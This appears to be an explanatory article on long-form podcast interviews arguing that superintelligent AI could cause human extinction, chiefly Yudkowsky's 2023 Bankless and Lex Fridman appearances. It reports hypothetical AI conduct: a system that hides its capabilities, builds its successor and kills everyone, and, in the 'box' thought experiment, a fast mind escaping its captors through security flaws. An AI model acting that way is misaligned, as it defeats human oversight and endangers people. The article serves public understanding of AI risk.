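# Long-form podcasts and video interviews as venues for arguments that AI will cause human extinction

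## What are these interviews, and what argument do they carry?

Since early 2023, a handful of researchers have gone on podcasts and video shows, often for hours, to argue that advanced artificial intelligence could kill every human being. The best known is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, has given many of the more recent interviews. Both come from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They argue that superintelligence, an AI better than any human, and than humanity as a whole, at every cognitive task, would probably kill everyone if it were built with present methods.

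A long-form interview is a lightly edited conversation of roughly an hour or more, available as audio, video or both. It normally has one guest and a host who is not an AI specialist. Bankless, for example, where Yudkowsky appeared in February 2023, is a cryptocurrency podcast. The political commentator Tucker Carlson talked with Soares for nearly two hours in an episode that premiered on 11 September 2026; Secondo Piano News' *Perché l'IA è pericolosa?* (2026) carries the transcript in Italian. Lex Fridman is an exception, since he has done AI research. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (March 2023) runs past three hours and eighteen minutes, according to its chapter list. Transcripts are sometimes edited more heavily than recordings. Yascha Mounk, the founder of the magazine Persuasion, interviewed Soares about his book, and the magazine notes that it condensed the transcript.

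A television news segment lasts a few minutes, and the guest gets perhaps three answers. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists one on Fox News, in which Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, tied a newly released AI model to broader fears about the technology. In a moderated debate, the guest has more time but must share it. Soares was one of six panellists at the 2026 Isaac Asimov debate, which the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson hosted. The author of an essay has unlimited space and can define terms and fix mistakes before publication, but readers can't interrupt. In a long interview, the host can. Pushback is a host's objection, request for evidence or refusal to accept a premise. A host may also steelman an opposing view by restating it in the strongest form he can find.

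Many people encounter these conversations only through clips, which last seconds or a few minutes and circulate separately from the full interview. Episodes of *Doom Debates* usually begin with a cold open, a clip played before the introduction to hold the audience. The show reverses the usual roles, because its host, the technology entrepreneur Liron Shapira, believes the extinction argument and many of his guests do not.

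### The argument in five steps

Soares gave Carlson a compact version in his first answer. If people race to build machines much smarter than any human, without really knowing what they are doing, the likeliest result is that the machines slip out of control and do what they want. Humanity then dies out as a side effect, much as humans have wiped out other species without hating them. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

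1. Machines can become far more capable than people at every kind of thinking.
2. Present training methods do not reliably give a machine the goals its makers intend.
3. Most of the goals a machine might end up with, pursued far enough, conflict with human survival.
4. In a conflict with a far more capable opponent, humans lose.
5. There may be no second try.

The argument's conclusion is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone will die if anybody builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques (reprinted in MIRI, 2025). They add that nobody has built it yet and that people can still prevent it.

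Few of the guests deny that machines could surpass humans, but they disagree about when and how fast. Soares told Carlson that the companies are trying to build such machines and that it remains to be seen whether they will succeed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts a rapid path to superintelligence, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. They disagreed about how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, a self-reinforcing burst of AI progress, would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent and Kokotajlo at more than 50 percent.

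Specialists disagree over the claim about training. Engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line. They set up a large network and a way of scoring it, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the scores improve. Any drives the system acquires during training are a by-product, which is what MIRI means by its slogan "grown, not crafted". Guests often explain the point through evolution. Natural selection in effect scored our ancestors on how many descendants they left, and it produced people who love sugar and use contraception. Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, discussed with Soares the "alien drives" that training may produce and how far the comparison with evolution holds.

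Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at several AI laboratories and at Britain's AI Security Institute, thinks the problem is more tractable than Yudkowsky does. The two debated for 90 minutes at a conference in August 2026, and gustaf (2026) transcribed the debate in *Transcript*, posted on the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expects aligning superintelligence to be beyond the ability of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

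Today's chatbots mostly behave well, and part of the disagreement is over how much we can learn from this about later systems. Kokotajlo and Erdil found that this was one crux between them, meaning a point on which changing their minds would change their conclusions. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks we can learn little from it. He told Shapira, in *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, that he expects a different kind of AI, which he calls ruthless and sociopathic, to follow the present one. If he is right, years of good behaviour by chatbots would be only weak evidence against the argument that AI will cause human extinction, but it would also be harder to say what strong evidence against it would look like.

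Two ideas support the claim that most goals conflict with our survival. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might have no goal except making paperclips. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means: energy and raw materials, which humans also need, and nobody able to switch the machine off.

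Ben Goertzel has helped to organise research on general AI since the 2000s and is optimistic about it. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told Shapira that orthogonality is "a very dishonest and misleading idea". But he also said he had not quite managed to convince himself that a superintelligence would very probably converge on compassion. So he hopes that such a machine would have good goals, but has no argument that it will.

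Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist who considers the danger low, made a more specific objection in *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (Shapira, 2026). He said that a machine that had read every book could examine its own urge to make paperclips and change it. Defenders of the argument answer that the machine would judge the change by its existing goals, and fewer paperclips would be a bad result by those goals.

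Israetel also doubts that a superintelligence would win. When Shapira imagined one with a thousand nuclear weapons, Israetel asked how it would get them. Other sceptics would use AIs to guard against other AIs. Craig Kaplan, who has built AI systems since the 1980s, told Shapira in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* that a network of AIs could check one another's work faster than any human can think. His plan depends on the AIs not uniting against humans, so it needs some success at alignment before it can start.

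On 4 May 2026, Yudkowsky published "Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI", an essay on the lack of a second try at building superintelligence safely. Shapira (2026) discussed it on air that week in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*. When a rocket explodes, engineers ordinarily study the wreckage and build a better one, but if the first superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone, nobody will be left to learn from the failure. People who expect gradual progress reply that weaker systems will provide the practice runs. Yudkowsky answers that a system too weak to defeat humanity cannot show how it would act once it could, so the test that matters comes only with a system strong enough to win. How much people can learn about strong systems from weak ones is an unsettled empirical question.

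Speakers often sum up their view as a p(doom), their stated probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Soha's *Chuyên gia an toàn AI ngừng tiết kiệm hưu trí*, a Vietnamese report on Soares's appearance on an *Atlantic* podcast, says he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity within ten years above 50 percent. It also notes that experts disagree on whether the scenario is possible. Kaplan says 10 percent. People who give the same figure can still disagree about most of the steps in the argument. Shapira and Emad Mostaque, the former head of the image-generation company Stability AI, both say 50 percent. But in Shapira's *Emad Mostaque Has A 50% P(Doom) & A Plan To Lower It*, Mostaque said he would lower his number if a model came out that a well-known hacker could not trick into dropping its restrictions, a concern as much about people misusing AI as about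 an AI's own aims.

A doomer is someone with a high p(doom). The label is often hostile, but some people use it for themselves. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, introduced Soares to his listeners as one of the world's leading AI doomers.

A listener can also accept the argument but disagree with the proposed solution. In The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 327 Nate Soares on Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), Rutt and Soares discussed how AI systems grow, then the difficulty of getting a mind to pursue a chosen goal, and then the treaty Soares wants against the race to superintelligence. Rutt said he tentatively thought the treaty was a mistake.

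### Where the argument came from

Yudkowsky and his early readers worked out most of this argument in writing, for each other. Goertzel recalls arguing with him on mailing lists for futurists, and in 2010 published an essay against what he called the "scary idea" of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). The discussion later moved from the mailing lists to the blog Overcoming Bias and its successor, LessWrong. Shapira says in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* that he came across the blog in college and has held its view of AI for half his life.

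People who came to the argument that way had read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning, and could use the term "orthogonality" without explaining it. Most podcast listeners have not read the essays. The page for Fridman's episode links to "AGI Ruin", a forum post in which Yudkowsky lists the reasons he expects disaster, and the notes for Kaplan's episode link to the Sequences and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on orthogonality.

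Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that the biggest challenge for MIRI's staff was finding the words to explain sometimes technical ideas with upsetting implications to people less familiar with the subject than MIRI's usual audience. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people in their own circle misread the argument, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult material to ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work, and by spring 2024 the communications manager had concluded that this disagreement was a major obstacle to releasing anything.

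### From 2018 to 2026

Yudkowsky had spoken to a general audience before the current wave of interviews. In 2018 he discussed the dangers of AI at length with Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster. At the time, MIRI still aimed its outreach at technical people who might do alignment research themselves.

The wave of interviews began after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless in February 2023 and on Fridman's show in March, and that spring Dwarkesh Patel spent four hours offering him reasons why AI might not kill everyone. Yudkowsky also wrote an article for *TIME* and gave a TED talk. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) reports that MIRI rated Yudkowsky's less famous multi-hour conversation with Logan Bartlett best on substance.

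MIRI changed course in the same year. Its founders had set it up in 2000 to speed up AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and from about 2003 MIRI worked on alignment. By the end of 2020, Soares was writing that its latest research push had largely failed. In its 2024 mission and strategy update, MIRI says it had come to think technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. It also says it had become a little more hopeful about governments, partly because the public had reacted better than it expected, including to the Bankless interview and the *TIME* article.

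One member of staff, Lisa Thiergart, who managed the research programme, dissented in a footnote. She thought that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage, and that technical arguments for government advisers and laboratory decision-makers were needed more than philosophical arguments for the public.

MIRI published a communications strategy on 29 May 2024 for persuading the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Its main audience is policymakers, but it also wants to reach the general public because elected politicians try to please their voters. MIRI rejected advice to adopt a more diplomatic tone, arguing that other organisations already offered a watered-down message and that only the full message would move anyone to act so drastically. It classes interviews as "wave" content, which follows the news and directs curious people to "rock"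 content such as books and websites. MIRI admits that it finds the effect of each channel hard to measure. It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already a bottleneck.

Demand for interviews fell in 2024 and rose again with the release of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Soares, Yudkowsky or both talked with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*, the science communicator Hank Green and, again, Sam Harris. MIRI counts millions of views for the appearances around the book. Views are a weak measure of attention, and researchers sometimes prefer viewer-minutes, the total number of minutes people spend watching a video. Neither measures whether viewers were persuaded.

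In 2026 Soares gave long interviews to outlets across the political spectrum, from Novara Media on the British left to Carlson's show. He also spoke with staff of The American Conservative, the magazine that produces *TAC Right Now*. The blurb for another of his appearances that year, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, begins from the premise that the public had moved on. By autumn, after a series of incidents with rogue AI systems and calls from company heads for a slowdown, MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun.

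Researchers outside MIRI also use interviews to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks and has since done so in many interviews. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Fridman in 2024 that he thinks catastrophe is close to certain because he believes nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, appeared on Bankless two months after Yudkowsky. He gave lower odds of disaster and described a more gradual way it might happen.

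Forecasters have also appeared in these interviews. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo for a *New York Times* podcast in May 2025. Rodriguez recorded an episode with him that September for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Patel brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together in November 2026 expecting a debate, but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought.

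## What happened in the Bankless interview of February 2023?

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, the hosts of Bankless, had not made an episode on AI before they invited Yudkowsky. They planned to start with ChatGPT, move on to superintelligence and finish with what AI would mean for crypto, but they never got to crypto. Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023) came out on 20 February and runs for an hour and 38 minutes as audio.

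The hosts recorded the introduction after the conversation and used much of it to warn and apologise. Adams told listeners to skip the episode if they weren't ready for an existential crisis, and said the conversation had left him shaken. He wanted to refute some of his guest's claims, but admitted that he didn't "even know enough to fully disagree". He also acknowledged mistakes as an interviewer, such as sometimes asking several questions at once when Yudkowsky could only deal with one, and said the bluntness of the answers had caught both hosts unprepared. Hoffman explained that every Bankless episode follows a written agenda, and that there seemed no point in continuing with this episode's agenda once they had reached the subject of the end of humanity.

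Late in the conversation, Adams mentioned that he had read a lot of Yudkowsky's writing and heard his 2018 interview with Sam Harris. But neither host had training in AI, so they would have run out of objections fairly quickly whether or not the argument was sound. A listener therefore can't learn much from the moments when they stop objecting.

### From ChatGPT to a chess engine

Adams began by asking how worried people should be about ChatGPT itself. "Zero", said Yudkowsky, because it was not smart enough to do anything really wrong. Adams asked how he knew. Yudkowsky said that people kept finding new prompts that got more out of the program, but each discovery extended its abilities only slightly, and taking over the world would require a very large increase. It was a good exchange because Yudkowsky gave evidence that anyone with a ChatGPT account could look into.

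Hoffman asked whether the excitement was just another fad. Yudkowsky hoped it was, and that language models would stop improving within a generation, followed by a ten-year lull. He thought their basic weakness was unreliability, which limited them to jobs where being right 80 percent of the time is enough. But he did not predict a lull, because so much money was going into the field that even the one percent spent well would accomplish something. Later he said he didn't think this line of technology would end the world, then added that maybe it would, in "like GPT-7".

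The lull has not come. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's estimate was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released a month after the interview, and more than four hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

The interview format let Yudkowsky check that his audience knew the efficient market hypothesis before he used it to explain superintelligence. Adams assured him that everyone listening was a crypto investor and knew it. Yudkowsky said that a share price is not perfect, but you can't expect to beat it because it already reflects whatever you know. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish may not find the best possible move, but you will do worse if you overrule it. A superintelligence, he argued, would have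 that kind of advantage over all of humanity in everything.

Adams then asked how people would experience such a machine. Yudkowsky replied that they mostly wouldn't, because they would be dead. Adams laughed and said "What?" This exchange came about half an hour into the episode, including a ten-minute introduction. Yudkowsky went on to describe an AI that learns to write its own successor, hides what it can do and kills everyone at once with microscopic machines.

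Hoffman went back over the ideas one at a time. When he mentioned that AIs might enslave people, Yudkowsky corrected him, and Adams joined in, "Murder, David." Adams asked why the AI would hate us. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't. He said it would care about something that didn't involve us, and "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else".

Hoffman suggested that nobody could know what would happen after superintelligence arrived, since nobody can see past an event horizon. Yudkowsky disagreed, returning to the example of the chess engine. He said he could not predict Stockfish's moves against him unless he played as well as Stockfish did, but he could predict that it would win. He claimed that he could likewise predict that everyone would die, even though he did not know how.

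The chess analogy clearly shows how someone can confidently predict an outcome without knowing the steps. But Stockfish's programmers built it to win, and it can win only if its opponent loses. The analogy gives no evidence about whether an AI would have goals that lead to human deaths.

### Evolution as evidence

Adams took up that question next, along with several others. He asked why an AI couldn't be like a gentle parent, what its goals would be, why they couldn't overlap with some of ours, and why it couldn't treat us as we treat ants, which we mostly ignore. Yudkowsky remarked that there were several questions there and addressed the first. He said that some possible minds are as nice as humans and some are nicer, but nobody knows how to pick one out and build it. He then invited the hosts to choose the next question, and Adams chose a new one. The question about ants wasn't discussed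 until the session with listeners.

Yudkowsky was then asked why it is so hard to align an AI with even basic morality. He said a simpler task was enough to show the difficulty, and gave the example of making a copy of a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. An AI would have to invent new technology to do this, so keeping the AI stupid wouldn't be a way to make the task safe. He thought nobody knew how to align an AI even for that task.

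Yudkowsky's evidence was the comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet nobody knew what a gene was until scientists discovered genes, and people now use condoms. He said that if evolution had been a competent engineer, men would be fighting for the right to donate to sperm banks.

Yudkowsky said that no law of physics, mathematics or logic guarantees that optimising for a simple target yields an intelligence that wants the target. This is a weaker claim than that training will fail. The single case of evolution shows that the mismatch can happen, but a sceptic might think it less likely when engineers watch the process and correct it, as nobody did for evolution. Yudkowsky briefly gave a reason to expect worse from AI training. He argued that evolution tends to find simple solutions because it has to pass its results through the genome, which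 is a narrow channel. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's numbers during training, has no such limit and may instil thousands of odd little wants.

Hoffman then asked what the parallel with AI was. Yudkowsky answered that a mismatch was the obvious expectation, and asked what new law would make the result different this time. This shifted the burden of proof to anyone who doubted the comparison, and neither host challenged this.

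Adams next asked whether this was the consensus view, why other smart people weren't alarmed, and whether Yudkowsky could make the strongest case for their side. Yudkowsky said it was not the consensus, and that eminent scientists made fun of the idea without engaging with it. He told listeners to look up his written reply to one of them, the AI researcher François Chollet. Better-informed critics, he said, had the optimism of a young field. He compared them to the founders of AI research, who proposed in 1955 that ten people could make substantial progress on language and self-improvement in two months. He said scientists usually learn pessimism by failing and trying again, and he thought humanity would solve alignment too if it had fifty years and unlimited retries. Yudkowsky had explained why he thought his critics were mistaken without giving their best argument, and Adams did not ask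 for it again.

Hoffman thought of *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people refuse to notice an approaching comet, and asked Yudkowsky what he would do with "God mode" for the 2020s. Yudkowsky said he would shut down the big clusters of AI chips and put the most talented researchers on an island to invent a different kind of AI. He doubted that ten years would be enough even then.

### The ten-year-old and the doctor

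A little over an hour in, Adams said he had some questions from "the 10-year-old in me" that many listeners probably shared. He asked why people couldn't build good AIs to fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows how to make a good one, so the first very powerful AI will be bad and will kill everyone before anybody can build its opponent. This answer assumes that one system gets far ahead of all the others, which Robin Hanson contested on the same show two months later.

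Adams also asked why everyone couldn't simply agree to be very careful, given that humanity had lived with nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Yudkowsky said AI was a much harder problem. He asked the hosts to imagine nuclear weapons that could be made from laundry detergent and that spat out gold as they grew, until they reached a size nobody could calculate and ignited the atmosphere. Politicians might ban large ones if every scientist arrived at the same threshold, he said, but there was no threshold to show them. The people running the leading laboratories also seemed to him openly contemptuous of the danger.

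When asked whether there would at least be a warning, as with global warming, Yudkowsky made his most exact prediction of the interview, that superintelligence will kill everyone before lesser AIs have killed one million people. A million deaths from lesser AIs would disprove this, but nobody would survive to confirm it.

By this stage Adams had given up on his plan to discuss crypto, the metaverse and AI, which he said now felt pointless. He asked what a younger listener with more stamina should do. Yudkowsky had no good answer. He said people with an unusual talent for finding holes in secure systems might try alignment, and others might try to break AI systems to learn how they work. He also said he wasn't quite sure what he would do with another $50 million if someone gave it to MIRI.

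Adams compared the conversation to hearing from a doctor that you have a terminal illness. Asked how long they had, Yudkowsky said he couldn't know. It might be three years or 15, but he didn't expect it to be 50 unless some other catastrophe came first. He pointed out that the physicist Enrico Fermi, two years before building the first nuclear reactor, had said chain reactions were 50 years away, if they were possible at all.

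Adams said a patient would also want a second opinion, and he asked whom to consult. Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano as the person who disagreed with him and held a coherent technical view. He also suggested the journalist Kelsey Piper; Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had worked closely with Christiano; and Hanson, an economist he had debated about the future of AI more than a decade earlier. He said opponents were easy to find, but few of them would hold up under a few minutes of cross-examination by someone who knew what to ask.

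The medical comparison gave Yudkowsky more authority than he had claimed. A doctor who delivers a terminal diagnosis normally has test results that other doctors would read the same way, but Yudkowsky had just told the hosts that his view was not the consensus.

### Why Yudkowsky went on the show

Yudkowsky told Adams he was on a kind of sabbatical, "which is why I have time for podcasts". He had worked on the problem for twenty years, had concluded that everyone was going to die and felt burned out.

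Adams remarked that Yudkowsky sounded more dire than he had with Harris in 2018. Yudkowsky traced the change to a conference on AI risk that Elon Musk had attended. Yudkowsky had hoped that powerful people would finally take the danger seriously. Instead, the conference led to OpenAI in 2015, whose founders wanted to share the technology openly. He thought this was close to the worst possible response, and he did his "crying late at night" then. He had since tried his remaining ideas and run out. Meanwhile, AI had become impressive enough that he could say what he thought without baffling people.

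When Adams asked what he wanted listeners to take away, Yudkowsky said he had no concrete hopes. He thought the episode would most likely do more harm than good, because it would attract people with clever solutions of the kind he had been arguing against since about 2003. But somebody with the right degree of pessimism might hear it and think of something he had missed, so he said he might as well go on the podcast "as an experiment" and say what he thought. His only advice to the audience was not to make things worse.

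He also told the hosts that any hope lay in a technical solution, and that people hoping for a political one had not understood the technical problem. MIRI nevertheless turned towards governments later. If MIRI is right that the public's reaction to this interview contributed to that change, the interview had an effect that Yudkowsky had not expected.

At the end of the interview, Adams said he was almost at a loss for words, and Hoffman said he'd had nothing to say for a while. When Adams read the show's standard disclaimer that crypto is risky and listeners could lose everything, Hoffman replied that it was "apparently not as risky as AI".

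### Questions from listeners

The hosts normally reserve their recorded discussion after each episode for paying subscribers, but they released this one to everyone the next day, in Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), with a note that the fate of humanity might depend on it. Yudkowsky had offered to come back for questions, and he soon did so live on Twitter Spaces, the site's audio chat service. The session was also an event for people interested in a digital collectible of the episode. Bankless advertised that 10 percent of the proceeds would go to MIRI.

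Listeners asked harder questions than the hosts had. One pointed out that a program needs hands, and that even in Yudkowsky's own scenario the AI had relied on humans to do things for it. Yudkowsky agreed that it would probably start by getting people to carry out tasks, but said it would then build its own equipment because people are very slow. Hoffman asked whether this depended on robots that nobody had yet invented. Yudkowsky said it depended on the AI being able to invent them, just as humans had invented technology that didn't exist on the savanna. The disagreement came down to how much a mind can achieve by thinking better and faster, and the exchange ended there.

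Another listener asked why an AI wouldn't just leave Earth and ignore us. Yudkowsky conceded that the AI would need to care about humans only a tiny bit to spare them. But he argued that getting it to care a tiny bit was the same problem as getting it to care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs somebody to write all of Windows 11. When Adams brought up the many animals that live alongside humans, Yudkowsky said that we keep cows because we can't yet design something better at turning grass into meat. A superintelligence could design better things than natural selection did, he argued, so it would have no such reason to keep us.

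Members of the show's online community had also suggested that because AI learns from human writing, it must learn human values too. Yudkowsky called this "a distant glimmer of hope". An AI trained to predict people probably learns something about what they value, he said, but nobody knew how to find that knowledge inside the system and make it guide the system's plans. He was less patient with the idea of asking a very capable AI to solve alignment. The AI would have to be aligned already to give an honest answer, he said, and people would struggle to tell whether it was lying.

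Adams reported that some people dismissed the episode as the latest in a long line of failed prophecies. Yudkowsky replied that people who knew nothing about either nuclear weapons or AI could not tell the two warnings apart. He said that studying the psychology of those who issue warnings would not help them, and that they had to look at how the technology worked. This is a fair point, but most listeners to a crypto podcast cannot check claims about the inside of a neural network, and the hosts had already said they couldn't either.

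Adams closed by asking what would have gone right if humanity were still thriving in a hundred years. Yudkowsky answered that somebody would have solved alignment and the superintelligences would be quite nice to humans. He pictured beings of light having fun on computers powered by the Sun, with the Earth perhaps kept as a park.

Readers of LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky started, transcribed both sessions. The first versions contained many errors, partly because of gaps in the audio, even though one volunteer had spent more than eight hours correcting the software's output. A corrected transcript of both sessions appeared about two weeks after the interview. Critics could then quote Yudkowsky exactly, and the alignment researcher Quintin Pope soon published a long list of objections. One commenter on LessWrong, a biologist, thought the interviewers had sounded quite sane and their guest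 had treated possibilities as certainties. Others replied that what sounded like assumptions were conclusions Yudkowsky had argued for at length in writing.

### The second opinions

The hosts did consult other experts, starting with Robin Hanson. Subscribers could hear him from 15 April in Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), and the public could two days later in Bankless' *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023). A blogger who had seen both the Yudkowsky and Hanson episodes wrote in New Savanna's *A strange and interesting podcast on AI, AI Doom, and the future* (2023) that the hosts knew about crypto but not about AI, and that Yudkowsky had blindsided them. Hanson, by contrast, "patiently pours water" on Yudkowsky's version of the future, the blogger wrote.

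Christiano followed a week later. By then he was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), the hosts asked him how big, how hard and how solvable the alignment problem was. These questions were better prepared than the ones in February and allowed answers other than yes or no.

Christiano put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at 10 to 20 percent. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman told readers that this answer "wasn't too optimistic", that the show was sounding the alarm and that they should spread the word. He summarised Hanson's position as possible but not probable. So two of the first three guests thought humanity would probably be fine, but Hoffman still wanted the public warned. His reasoning holds up, since a 10 percent chance of everyone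 dying is reason enough for alarm. But his argument differs from Yudkowsky's, and a listener can accept it while rejecting much of what Yudkowsky said in February.

The next guests were closer to Yudkowsky. In June Hoffman talked with Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, an AI company where Yudkowsky had said he might work after his sabbatical. In Bankless' *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy* (2023), they discussed how AI could end humanity and the companies racing to build it. Bankless' *Revolutionizing AI* (2023), a two-hour episode released in July, came from Zuzalu, a gathering of crypto and AI enthusiasts. It featured Soares and Deger Turan, who argued that people must align with one another before they can align AI. People at Zuzalu had also been discussing how AI agents might use the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, a subject similar to the one Adams and Hoffman had dropped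 in February, but the episode was again mainly about alignment.

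## What happened in the Lex Fridman interview of March 2023?

Fridman released his interview with Yudkowsky on 30 March 2023, 16 days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In between, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. On 29 March, *TIME* published his article calling for an indefinite worldwide shutdown, enforced by airstrikes on data centres if necessary. Fridman had also just released a conversation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

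The first 23 minutes after the introduction were about GPT-4. Yudkowsky admitted that it was smarter than he had thought this technology would become. He had expected a clearly general intelligence to need further discoveries on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Instead, OpenAI had apparently taken much the same design as GPT-3, used far more computing power, and produced something that was hard to classify. He was trying to predict what he would be wrong about next, and he worried that GPT-5 might be indisputably general.

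Yudkowsky's admission partly helps his opponents. If general ability arrives by degrees, people get more time to study intermediate systems, as those who expect gradual progress have always said. The admission also supports the more worrying lesson Yudkowsky drew, that simply adding computing power takes AI further than he had believed.

### The argument about steelmanning

The next fifteen minutes were about whether OpenAI should publish the workings of GPT-4. Yudkowsky was firmly against it, and proposed that the company rename itself "Closed AI" and sell the system quietly to businesses, since publishing it would use up whatever time remained. Fridman saw a case for openness while the systems were still fairly weak. Yudkowsky also said he did not believe in steelmanning, which Fridman values as a way of treating people he disagrees with.

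His first reason was that he wanted people to describe what he actually thought, not improve on it or interpret it charitably. He said that a listener who replaces a strange claim with a more reasonable one has stopped trying to understand the speaker and has probably missed the point. He preferred what the economist Bryan Caplan calls the ideological Turing test, in which you describe an opponent's position so accurately that nobody can tell your description from the opponent's own.

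Fridman answered that this was more or less what he meant. He had read Yudkowsky's list "AGI Ruin" and thought some of its points were stronger than others. He said steelmanning the list would mean choosing the best points and presenting them eloquently. Yudkowsky asked whether Fridman would believe the points he presented. Fridman said that when he empathises with someone, part of him does believe what they believe. When Yudkowsky asked whether he would bet money on it, Fridman said he would give it some probability. Yudkowsky then asked what probability he gave to the young-earth creationist belief that God made the world a few thousand years ago. Fridman said it had to be more than zero, but he wouldn't name a figure because he thought listeners hear every probability as zero, fifty or a hundred percent.

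Much of this dispute was about the meaning of "steelman". Fridman used it for the most persuasive faithful summary of a view, while Yudkowsky used it for an improved version that the person who held the view might not recognise. They also disagreed about the purpose of a conversation. Fridman thought he could do justice to a view by adopting it for a while. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether the view was true, and he thought willingness to bet on it was a better sign of belief than sympathy.

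The exchange helps explain why Yudkowsky hadn't given Adams the other side's best argument a month earlier. It doesn't fully excuse Yudkowsky, because a guest who endorses the ideological Turing test can fairly be expected to take it. He and Fridman spent the time on creationism and a flat Earth, but Fridman could have asked him to describe the case for publishing GPT-4 in words its supporters would accept. That would have respected Yudkowsky's objection and given the audience the opposing argument.

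### The fast mind in the box

The Lex Fridman Podcast's chapter list places the start of "How AGI may kill us" at 1:35:06. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) Yudkowsky began by asking Fridman to imagine himself trapped in a box connected to an alien civilisation's internet, running on a computer and so thinking vastly faster than the aliens who held him. He asked what Fridman would do.

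Yudkowsky wanted him to reason roughly as follows:

1. The aliens barely move from my point of view. While one of them finishes a sentence, I can make and discard a great many plans.
2. I want something about their world to be different, and I can't change it from in here.
3. I could persuade an alien to let me out, but I would spend ages waiting for each reply. A flaw in the computers' security would be quicker, and nobody would have to agree to anything.
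4. Once I'm out, I can do a great deal before the aliens understand what has happened.
5. Humans would be the slow aliens if they built a superintelligence.

Fridman accepted the setting but kept departing from Yudkowsky's argument. He first thought about winning over the aliens, which Yudkowsky wanted him to see as slow. He was also uneasy about the aim. To supply a motive, Yudkowsky suggested that the aliens might run something like factory farms that Fridman would want to shut down. This made the captive sympathetic, but it also raised the question of whether he would be doing harm, which interested Fridman more than how he would escape. Yudkowsky kept steering him back. He explained that he wanted to convey what it is like to be in conflict with something smarter than you, so the captive's reasons didn't matter.

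Fridman reacted reasonably to a badly matched example. As a decent person imagining himself with great power, he naturally asked what he ought to do with it, but the lesson depended on his setting that question aside. The extinction argument also needs an AI with a goal incompatible with human survival, but a listener who has just heard the captive express concern for its captors could easily conclude that a smarter mind would be concerned for us.

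The chapter lasts 52 minutes, about a quarter of the episode. The box takes up only part of it, but Yudkowsky returned to it several times. About 2 hours 50 minutes into the episode, in the chapter on consciousness, he used a variation in which someone sends him to a distant galaxy of much stupider aliens. The chapter on evolution, his main evidence that training produces unintended goals, lasts only six and a half minutes.

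He had already made the point faster, in a few sentences, in the question session for Bankless listeners. He asked people to imagine a civilisation of a billion John von Neumanns, the mathematician famous for his quickness, thinking at 10,000 times human speed and connected to the internet. At that speed, they would do about 27 years of thinking in one of our days. He said they wouldn't depend on humans, who are "glacially slow".

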